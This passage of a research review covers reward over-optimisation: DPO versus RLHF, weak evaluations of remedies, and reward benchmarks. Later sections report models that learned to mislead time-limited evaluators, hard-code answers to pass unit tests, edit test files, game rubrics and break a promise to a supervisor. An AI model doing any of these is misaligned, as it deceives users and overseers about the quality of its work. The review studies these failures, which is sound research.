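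*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that its method helps most when regularisation is weak. The method uses importance sampling, which reweights existing data to represent a different distribution.

### When DPO and RLHF give the same policy

DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Real networks cannot, and later work examined what happens without that assumption. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with two-stage RLHF, given unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

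| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the case |

DPO has an advantage over RLHF with a small reward model, because DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with policies of up to 175 billion parameters. When the policy is limited, RLHF has the advantage because it can learn the correct reward and then find the best policy available. Collecting new preference pairs during training does not always bring DPO up to RLHF's performance in that case.

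*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which a limited policy goes wrong even with unlimited comparisons from a perfect Bradley–Terry model. Three answers have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the first answer more likely makes the second less likely. It starts at θ = 0, with an expected reward of 1.

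Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. DPO then sets θ so that the implicit reward gap between them, λθ, equals the true gap of 1. At λ = 2, θ is 0.5, which makes the best answer the least likely and lowers expected reward to 0.88. RLHF with the true reward would instead set θ to about −0.33 and raise expected reward to about 1.13.

More labels of the same kind would not help, because the result depends on how often each pair of responses is compared in the data. Real policies have billions of parameters, but there are far more possible responses. Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the loss to fit rewards that the policy cannot express, and report that their method agrees with held-out human preferences better than DPO does.

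With limited data, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even when both networks are large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task where only k of d features affect the reward. With n samples, the reward model can use this sparsity to reduce its error at a rate of (k log d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. If 5 of 1,000 features are relevant, the second expression is about 29 times the first. DPO can't use the sparsity in the same way because its implicit reward also depends on how the policy is parameterised, which can hide the reward's simple structure.

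Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy makes each preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected answer 100 times as often as the preferred one, the true reward gap is 1 and the KL penalty weight λ is 0.5. The optimal policy improves the ratio by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so it still gives the rejected answer about 14 times as often. Yet the DPO loss falls from 0.69 under the reference policy to 0.31 under the optimal one.

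But this weakness comes from the objective that DPO and RLHF share. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's optimum also favours the rejected answer in this case, and DPO's derivation does not need their condition. They propose adding constraints that push the policy to favour the preferred answer outright. The example is also another reason not to judge a DPO run by its loss, which measures improvement over the reference policy and can fall while the policy still usually gives the worse answer.

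## Whether the tests of these remedies can be trusted

Most of the remedies did well in their inventors' own experiments. How much that proves depends on who labelled the training data, who judged the final answers and which rival methods the remedies were compared with. The table gives these details for ten papers from 2023 and 2024.

| Paper and remedy | Largest policy | Source of labels | Final judge | Rivals tried |
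|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues: ensembles | 1.4 billion parameters | Gold model | The same gold model | Single reward model, KL penalty |
| Eisenstein and colleagues: ensembles | 770 million for summaries; a small PaLM 2 for dialogue | People | Larger reward model; prompted PaLM 2 | Single reward model |
| Moskovitz and colleagues: constraints | GPT-2 | None; automatic text scores | Other automatic text scores | PPO with a KL penalty |
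| Ramé and colleagues: WARM | – | Language model | The same language model; separate reward model | Single reward model, ensemble of two |
| Miao and colleagues: InfoRM | 7 billion | Gold model; people | Gold model; GPT-4 | KL penalty, ensemble, WARM |
| Chen and colleagues: *ODIN* | 7 billion | People | GPT-4; eight students | Length penalty, cap on rewards |
| Zhang and colleagues: AdvPO | 7 billion | People | GPT-4; human labellers | PPO, ensembles |
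| Wang and colleagues: log-sigmoid reward | A small PaLM 2 | People | Larger reward model; prompted PaLM 2 | Raw score |
| Rita and colleagues: matching demonstrations | 7 billion | People, in one task of three | Prompted language model | KL penalty, length penalty, imitation |
| Huang and colleagues: χPO | 1 billion | People | GPT-4o | DPO |

### Missing comparisons

Most of these papers compare a new method with a single reward model, a KL penalty or both. A developer choosing between a constraint, an information bottleneck and a separate output for length will find no experiment in the table that includes more than one of them. The table also has no experiment that compares a repaired version of DPO with a repaired reward model.

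The results of some later, wider comparisons conflict with the original findings. BSPO did much worse in Ono and colleagues' tests than in its original ones, and *ODIN* failed completely when Fu and colleagues tried it with a very light KL penalty.

Tuning probably explains part of the conflict. Miao and colleagues tried three learning rates for WARM, and InfoRM nearly tied with WARM on unfamiliar prompts when they used the best one. With WARM at twice that rate, InfoRM won 44.7% of comparisons and lost 17.5%, so less careful tuning of WARM would have made InfoRM look clearly better.

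The models are also small. No policy of known size in the table has more than 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest InstructGPT policy had in 2022. Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly mattered does not show that the same remedy would work best at every size.

### Two gaps between the score and the goal

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish what people want from what they approve when they judge answers in limited time. A reward model learns from the approvals. If h is the reward implied by people's approvals, the proxy's total error has two parts:

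$$\tilde r-r^*=\underbrace{(\tilde r-h)}_{\text{reward model's error}}+\underbrace{(h-r^*)}_{\text{labellers' error}}$$

When the same gold model supplies both the labels and the final scores, the labellers' judgement (h) equals the true reward (r*), so the labellers' error is zero by construction. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random does not reproduce people's systematic errors, such as trusting confident answers, because random flips average out with more data and systematic errors do not.

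Using people as final judges solves only part of this problem. If they judge answers as the labellers did, they also score them by h. Such a test can show that the reward model predicts the labellers' judgements badly, but not that those judgements were wrong.

### Over-optimisation with human raters

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used people both to provide the labels and to judge the trained policies. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. Sixteen crowdworkers, selected from 34 after a qualification test, compared pairs of the model's answers to 10,000 instructions. People then compared the trained policies with Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on their answers to 805 other instructions.

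The researchers optimised against the resulting reward model with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a policy on best-of-n answers. As proxy reward rose, the human win rate rose and then fell, so over-optimisation is not an artefact of using a gold model.

AlpacaFarm then replaced the people with simulated annotators. When a single GPT-4 prompt both labelled the training data and judged the results, the win rate did not fall with further optimisation. The prompt also rated best-of-1,024 much higher than PPO, although people had given PPO the higher win rate, 55% to 51%. Yet the prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. When the researchers used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped 25% of the training labels, the win rate rose and then fell, as it had with people.

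Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse and so cause stronger over-optimisation. They found that one annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for the GPT-4 prompt. But inconsistency cannot be the whole cause, since gold reward also fell with Gao and colleagues' noiseless labels. The GPT-4 curve might have fallen too with more optimisation or a smaller reward model.

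Most papers in the table that used a prompted language model used it only for verdicts, and on this use *AlpacaFarm* is more encouraging. The simulated pipeline ranked methods and existing models in almost the same order as the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.98. However, the systems ranged from an untuned model that won 6.5% of human comparisons to GPT-4, which won 70%, so most of them were easy to rank. Many remedies differ by only a few points. Simulated annotators put ChatGPT well ahead of the PPO policy, with win rates of 61% and 47%, while people put the PPO policy slightly ahead, at 55% to 53%. (Each pipeline trained its own PPO policy, so the judges may not account for the whole reversal.)

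Simulated annotators also have to be much stronger than the model being trained. Dubois and colleagues point out that developers of the most capable models have no such annotator.

### When evaluators approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured the labellers' error on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own.

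The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who mostly relied on a few simple tests.

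| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in how often people approved the output | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements by evaluators, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, so nearly all the extra approval was unearned. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the increase.

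Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they did not make less effort. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The coding model wrote tangled programs that were hard to check by reading, and its incorrect programs often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

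As a check, the researchers also trained models using correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so PPO alone does not explain the effect.

The programming result comes from a policy trained on a crude imitation of human checking rather than on a learned reward model. More time or better tools might also have helped the evaluators. But time pressure cannot explain the result for the task-specific reward model, because the labellers who supplied its training judgements had no time limit.

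### What this means for the remedies

Ensembles, bottlenecks and regularised reward models mostly try to shrink the reward model's error. Even without that error, the policy would still maximise evaluators' approval. Suppose evaluators approve 90% of correct answers, 41% of clumsy wrong answers and 65% of persuasive wrong ones. A policy that is right half the time can raise its approval rate from 65.5% to 77.5% just by making its wrong answers persuasive. If its wrong answers stayed clumsy, it would have to be right about three-quarters of the time to reach the same rate. A reward model that predicted evaluators' approval perfectly would reward both changes equally.

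Limiting how far the policy can move, or setting a target for its reward, can slow the exploitation of either error, because neither method requires the labels to be right. But these methods cannot separate a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one with the same score. Better evidence has to come from outside the original judgements, such as from longer examination by experts or tests that cannot be predicted from the policy's training.

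Artificial versions of the problem can also make a defence look better than it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a detector based on a model's internal activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but did little better than chance on errors that had emerged from ordinary RLHF. Random label flips are a similarly artificial substitute for human mistakes.

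### Does a benchmark score predict the policy?

Testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers takes much less compute than training a policy against it. *RewardBench* (2024) does this with prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer. The score is the reward model's accuracy at ranking the pairs. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher *RewardBench* scores correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

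To study the relationship in a controlled setting, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten 8-billion-parameter reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. Each model in turn served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the rise in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the rise from optimising the gold model directly. A proxy that produced a rise of 1.2 where the gold model produced 2 would score 0.6.

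Accuracy on *RewardBench* had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this score for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to very different policies. Giving the benchmark more responses per prompt improved its predictions, but using responses from the policy's own model did not consistently help. The most informative comparisons were between very good and middling responses for PPO, and between middling and poor ones for best-of-n.

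A simple model shows what accuracy would reveal if independent, normally distributed noise were the reward model's only error. Wen, Lou and colleagues solved this case numerically, but it also has an exact solution. If a is the accuracy on random pairs, the fraction of any rise in proxy score that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}=\cos^2(180^\circ\cdot a)$$

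This is 0.21 at 65% accuracy, 0.5 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%. In this case accuracy alone would determine the outcome, and gold reward would never fall. The experimental results departed from the curve. Gold reward barely declined for some pairs but clearly declined for others with similar accuracy, so the errors must have differed in kind as well as in size.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark for reward models. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling on mathematics, coding, factual questions and other tasks.

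With PPO, the benchmark identified poor reward models but did not distinguish between the decent ones. In experiments with 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models produced much worse policies, because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own model with a top reward model's recipe instead of using the top model itself.

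The best-of-16 and PPO experiments are weak tests of resistance to over-optimisation. Best-of-16 moves only 1.8 nats from the reference policy in KL divergence. For PPO, the researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run, which leaves out any decline after the peak.

### Accuracy and speed

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why an accurate reward model can be a poor training signal. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable parameter for each response. Without a KL penalty, the gradient of expected reward for response y is

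$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

If all the likely responses score almost the same, every gradient is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. The paper proves that the time needed for a given rise in reward grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six reward models and used another reward model as the gold reward. Five had been trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The sixth ranked every pair correctly but gave responses very similar scores. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they found that the perfectly accurate reward model raised gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones.

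The next table lists the correlations from the three studies. Razin and colleagues' figures are for the rise in gold reward after one pass over the prompts.

| Study and predictor | Best-of-n | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues: *RewardBench* accuracy | 0.75 (rank) | 0.61 (rank) |
| Malik and colleagues: *RewardBench 2* score | 0.87 | Little relation among decent reward models |
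| Razin and colleagues: accuracy on the policy's responses | – | −0.28 |
| Razin and colleagues: variance of scores | – | 0.83 |
| Razin and colleagues: accuracy and variance combined | – | 0.94 |

The negative correlation comes from only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, gold reward levelled off sooner with the less accurate proxies and sometimes fell. Higher variance speeds up the policy's movement, but accuracy affects whether it moves in a useful direction. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate for gold reward to rise as much.

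A method that compresses the differences in reward between likely responses will slow training. If researchers compare methods after a fixed number of steps, the slower policy can look resistant to over-optimisation simply because it has not yet reached the point where quality falls. Yang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both report better accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons, but this is only modest evidence that a reward model will produce a better policy.

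### A test that could settle the rivalry

A decisive comparison would give every method the same starting policies, at several sizes, and the same human preference data. All methods would have access to any demonstrations, so that gains from good reference responses are not attributed to the algorithm, as they partly were with AdvPO. The compute budget would cover everything a method needs, including extra ensemble members and the preliminary runs needed to set a constraint's thresholds. Each method would get the same number of tuning runs. The baselines would include a well-tuned KL penalty, early stopping and a single larger reward model.

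Researchers would judge each policy at several stages of training, with several random seeds, to tell whether a method continues to resist over-optimisation or only learns more slowly. They would also test the checkpoint that a developer would choose without access to the final judges, because a high peak is of little use if the developer cannot identify the checkpoint that reaches it.

People would make the final judgements without knowing which method wrote each answer. About 800 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level, but a preference of 52% to 48% would need about 4,900. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for 805 comparisons. At that price, collecting 805 comparisons for each of ten methods at five stages would cost about $12,000, for one policy size and one seed.

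Quick judgements like these would still miss the labellers' error. Catching it would require a second group of judges with expert knowledge, more time and, where possible, tasks with known answers. A method that did well with the quick judges but badly with the careful ones would have made the policy more convincing without making it better.

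## When the reward comes from tests, rubrics or a model judge

Developers can avoid a learned reward model when answers are easy to check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each response, for example by running unit tests, which check that code returns the right output for a given input. No program can check medical advice like this, so developers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have another language model judge which criteria a response meets. They can also give that model general instructions and have it score the response without a rubric.

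Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that all these rewards compress what people want into a much simpler score, so very different responses can score the same. For example, an invented proof that reaches the right answer can score as well as a valid one.

### Which errors come from learning

Much of the earlier diagnosis applies to any reward. The closed-form solution for the optimal policy and Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable reward both depend only on the scores, whatever produced them. But noisy labels and underspecification are problems only when developers fit a model to a limited set of comparisons. A set of unit tests has no fitted parameters that could vary between training runs.

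Distribution shift can make passing a test weaker evidence that a program is correct. The test's results don't become less accurate in the way a reward model's scores do, because the test checks the same inputs whichever policy wrote the program. But while a pass is good evidence if nearly all the reference policy's passing programs are correct, it may be weak evidence once training has made incorrect programs that pass common.

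| Source of the reward | Where its errors come from | What more data can do | What uncertainty estimates can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Noisy labels, labellers' habits, unfamiliar responses | Correct noise and gaps, but not habits that labellers share | Reveal some errors on unfamiliar responses |
| Unit tests | Inputs that no test covers, wrong expected outputs | Help only if it means more or better tests | Nothing, because repeated runs agree |
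| Written rubric | Missing or badly worded criteria, mistakes in applying them | Help only if it leads someone to revise the criteria | Reveal doubtful verdicts, but not missing criteria |
| Prompted judge | The judge's own biases, vague instructions | Help only if someone retrains the judge or improves its instructions | Reveal errors on which different judges disagree |

A rubric also needs a judge to apply it, so a rubric reward combines the errors in the last two rows.

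### A program that handles three inputs

Suppose a task asks for a program that finds the shortest route through any set of towns. The task description gives three maps with their answers, and the unit tests use the same three maps. A program that recognises these maps and returns the stored answers passes every test but cannot solve any other map.

Suppose also that the reference policy writes a correct program 0.1% of the time, a look-up program of this kind 0.9% of the time, and a program that fails the tests otherwise. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The closed-form solution then gives these probabilities at each KL weight λ:

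| | Before training | λ = 1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests: correct program | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% | 10% |
| Three tests: look-up program | 0.9% | 2.4% | 54% | 90% |
| With a fourth, hidden test: correct program | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |

With three tests, the look-up program is nine times as common as the correct one at every λ, because both get the same reward. In the earlier example, an overrated response displaced good ones because it scored higher. Here, training makes programs more likely to pass but doesn't increase the share of passing programs that are correct.

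An ensemble cannot change that mix. Five copies of the tests all return 1 for both programs, so the mean and the minimum are 1 and the variance is 0. In the earlier notation, the whole error is b, the part every member shares. A bottleneck like InfoRM's has nothing to compress, since the tests have no hidden state. If a reward model were trained on the test results instead, both programs would have the label "pass", and training would not push the bottleneck to keep the information that distinguishes them.

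The look-up program fails a fourth test on a map that the policy has not seen, so this test distinguishes it from a correct program. Strong optimisation then becomes better than weak optimisation, and at λ = 0.1 the policy writes a correct program 96% of the time. But better coverage gives diminishing returns against subtler faults. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests 37% of the time, and 300 random tests 5% of the time.

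Limiting optimisation is a cruder remedy, because λ = 1 keeps correct programs rare as well as look-up programs. That is still worthwhile if a broken program that appears to work does more harm than an obvious failure. A chi-squared penalty would change how quickly passing programs become common, but not the nine-to-one ratio, since it also treats responses with equal scores and equal starting probabilities alike. Aiming for a target reward doesn't help either, because both kinds of program hit the target exactly.

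### What a rubric leaves out

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge decides whether a response meets each criterion in a weighted rubric. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. A medical answer that meets every criterion scores 1 even if it recommends a dangerous dose, as long as no criterion covers doses.

The reward can therefore fail because the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet, or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these failures. In its experiments with a weak judge, described earlier, policies earned credit that stronger models would not have given. To find out whether a better judge would solve the problem, the researchers also trained a policy on medical questions with a strong judge and compared its answers with those of the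 model it was trained from.

A panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared the trained policy with the starting model in two ways. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Judging overall quality on five dimensions without the rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. If both figures cover the same prompts, the two verdicts conflicted on at least 64% of them.

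The same class of models judged both comparisons, so weak judging cannot easily explain the reversal. The policy had improved on the rubric's criteria and got worse on qualities outside them. The evidence is weaker on how much worse it got, because the judgements without a rubric also come from language models and have their own biases.

The result also exposes a gap in a common way of measuring over-optimisation. *Rubric Dropout* describes a protocol that grades the policy's responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from a different model family. It tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge counts as met, and the difference between the two judges' scores. It also tracks reward on the training tasks, to check that a remedy is not just slowing training down. But if both judges apply the same incomplete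 rubric, they can agree perfectly while the answers get worse.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy does not keep optimising the same rubric. If all criteria have equal weight and the number left out is fixed, each response's average reward is the same as before. Any benefit must then come from how the random variation affects training. The method also cannot supply a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar criticism of remedies applied during training, and proposes repairing the rubric before training begins.

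### Biased judges and reasoning judges

A prompted judge may have several biases at once, so researchers often cannot tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge. They can then see when the biased score diverges from the intended one, and study how easily a policy discovers each bias and how much it gains from it. The 2024 experiments on information bottlenecks lacked this kind of controlled test. But a bias added on purpose may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally.

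*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeats Gao and colleagues' experiment with language-model judges in place of reward models. When the training judge scored responses without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while those from a stronger, gold-standard judge began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges received very high scores from the gold-standard judge.

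Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found nearly the opposite in creative writing, where judges that answered immediately usually led to better policies. The difference may come from how the reasoning judges were trained. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and reinforcement learning without that step did not work as well. Imitation could make a judge more accurate, but it could also pass on the gold-standard judge's mistakes, which a policy could then exploit without losing gold reward.

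### Effects beyond the training task

These experiments all measure damage to the kind of answer that training rewards, but exploiting a reward may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its main finding, as summarised by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, was that models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's own coding environments went on to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nothing in training directly rewards the wider bad behaviour.

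One explanation is that if the model can tell that developers did not want it to use a trick to pass tests, rewarding the trick also teaches it to put earning approval ahead of what the developers intended. Inoculation prompting tests this idea by telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, for example because it helps developers find faults in their environments, so that the hack no longer conflicts with the instructions. Anthropic's researchers found that this reduced the wider misalignment.

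Later evidence is mixed. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the effect outside Anthropic's environments and, according to their title, only partly succeeded. A commenter on their post noted that misalignment was rare on all but one of the evaluations and that the error bars were fairly wide. The prompt asking the model to hack also produced the highest average rate of misalignment, which appears to conflict with Anthropic's result.

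*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to give a model the same permission through training data instead of a prompt. It trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent emergent misalignment. The wider effect of reward hacking therefore seems to depend on how training presents the hack, but nobody has yet found a dependable way to control that effect.

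### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a possible cause of such effects. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores its output. When the grader rewards the behaviour that developers want, ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader responds the same way as one that follows the developers' wishes.

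The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the grader's and users' preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, the model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

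Let p be how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users do not, and q how often it uses the same style when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model favours the grader's preferences. Log-odds keep the measure comparable between styles the model uses often and styles it uses rarely. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader's preferences.

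They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the trend arose just because later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents.

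In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The documents described a grader that rewarded completed tasks and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards completed tasks | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
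| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

When the late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more reliably than the early one. Testing only under that condition would suggest that training had made the model more honest.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models, which had learned to change the test files instead of solving coding tasks. Training them to hack had made them more likely to follow the grader's preferred style, although the documents never mentioned their hacks. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

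The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but did not find it. That counts against the idea that all RLVR produces reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, and warn that a negative result on a new model could mean the method needs further adjustment.

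### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Differences in training environments could explain why reward-seeking appears in some models and not others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with a simpler model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

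For example, suppose each environment has its own trick for earning reward, which starts out a million times as likely as reward-seeking. A full training run multiplies the odds of any strategy that earns reward throughout by a billion. With one environment, both strategies gain equally, so the trick stays a million times as likely. With ten environments, each trick earns reward in only a tenth of the run, so its odds rise about eightfold, while the odds of reward-seeking still rise a billionfold. Reward-seeking ends up about 126 times as likely as any one trick.

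This assumes that reward-seeking works as well as the trick in every environment, and that practice in one environment carries over fully to the others. If both assumptions hold, adding environments to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks could favour reward-seeking, a more general form of the same problem.

### Drifting into errors and modelling the grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a model can hack a reward without reasoning about the grader, and can reason about the grader without hacking the reward. The route-finding task shows all four combinations:

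| | Reasons about what the grader rewards | Does not reason about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the tests | Works out that a look-up program will pass, and submits one | Writes look-up programs because similar ones earned reward before |
| Solves the task | Writes a correct program because it expects hidden tests | Writes a correct program without considering the tests |

Researchers designed the remedies of 2023 and 2024 for policies that drift into errors because responses containing them earned reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately.

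These remedies can still reduce the number of errors available for a reward-seeking model to exploit. But even a perfect reward would give the same score to a model that solves the task for its own sake and one that solves it because it expects hidden tests. The proxy and gold curves would match for both models, so the standard measurement of over-optimisation would not distinguish them. Yet they could behave very differently on a task with weak tests or none. A model that reasons about graders could also recognise an error in a test suite it has never seen, whereas a drifting policy has to produce a response that exploits the error before training can reinforce it.

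Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training, since a sudden rise in grader-following could mean that the reward has started to favour something the developers did not intend. They have not tested whether these repeated measurements would give a warning early enough to be useful.
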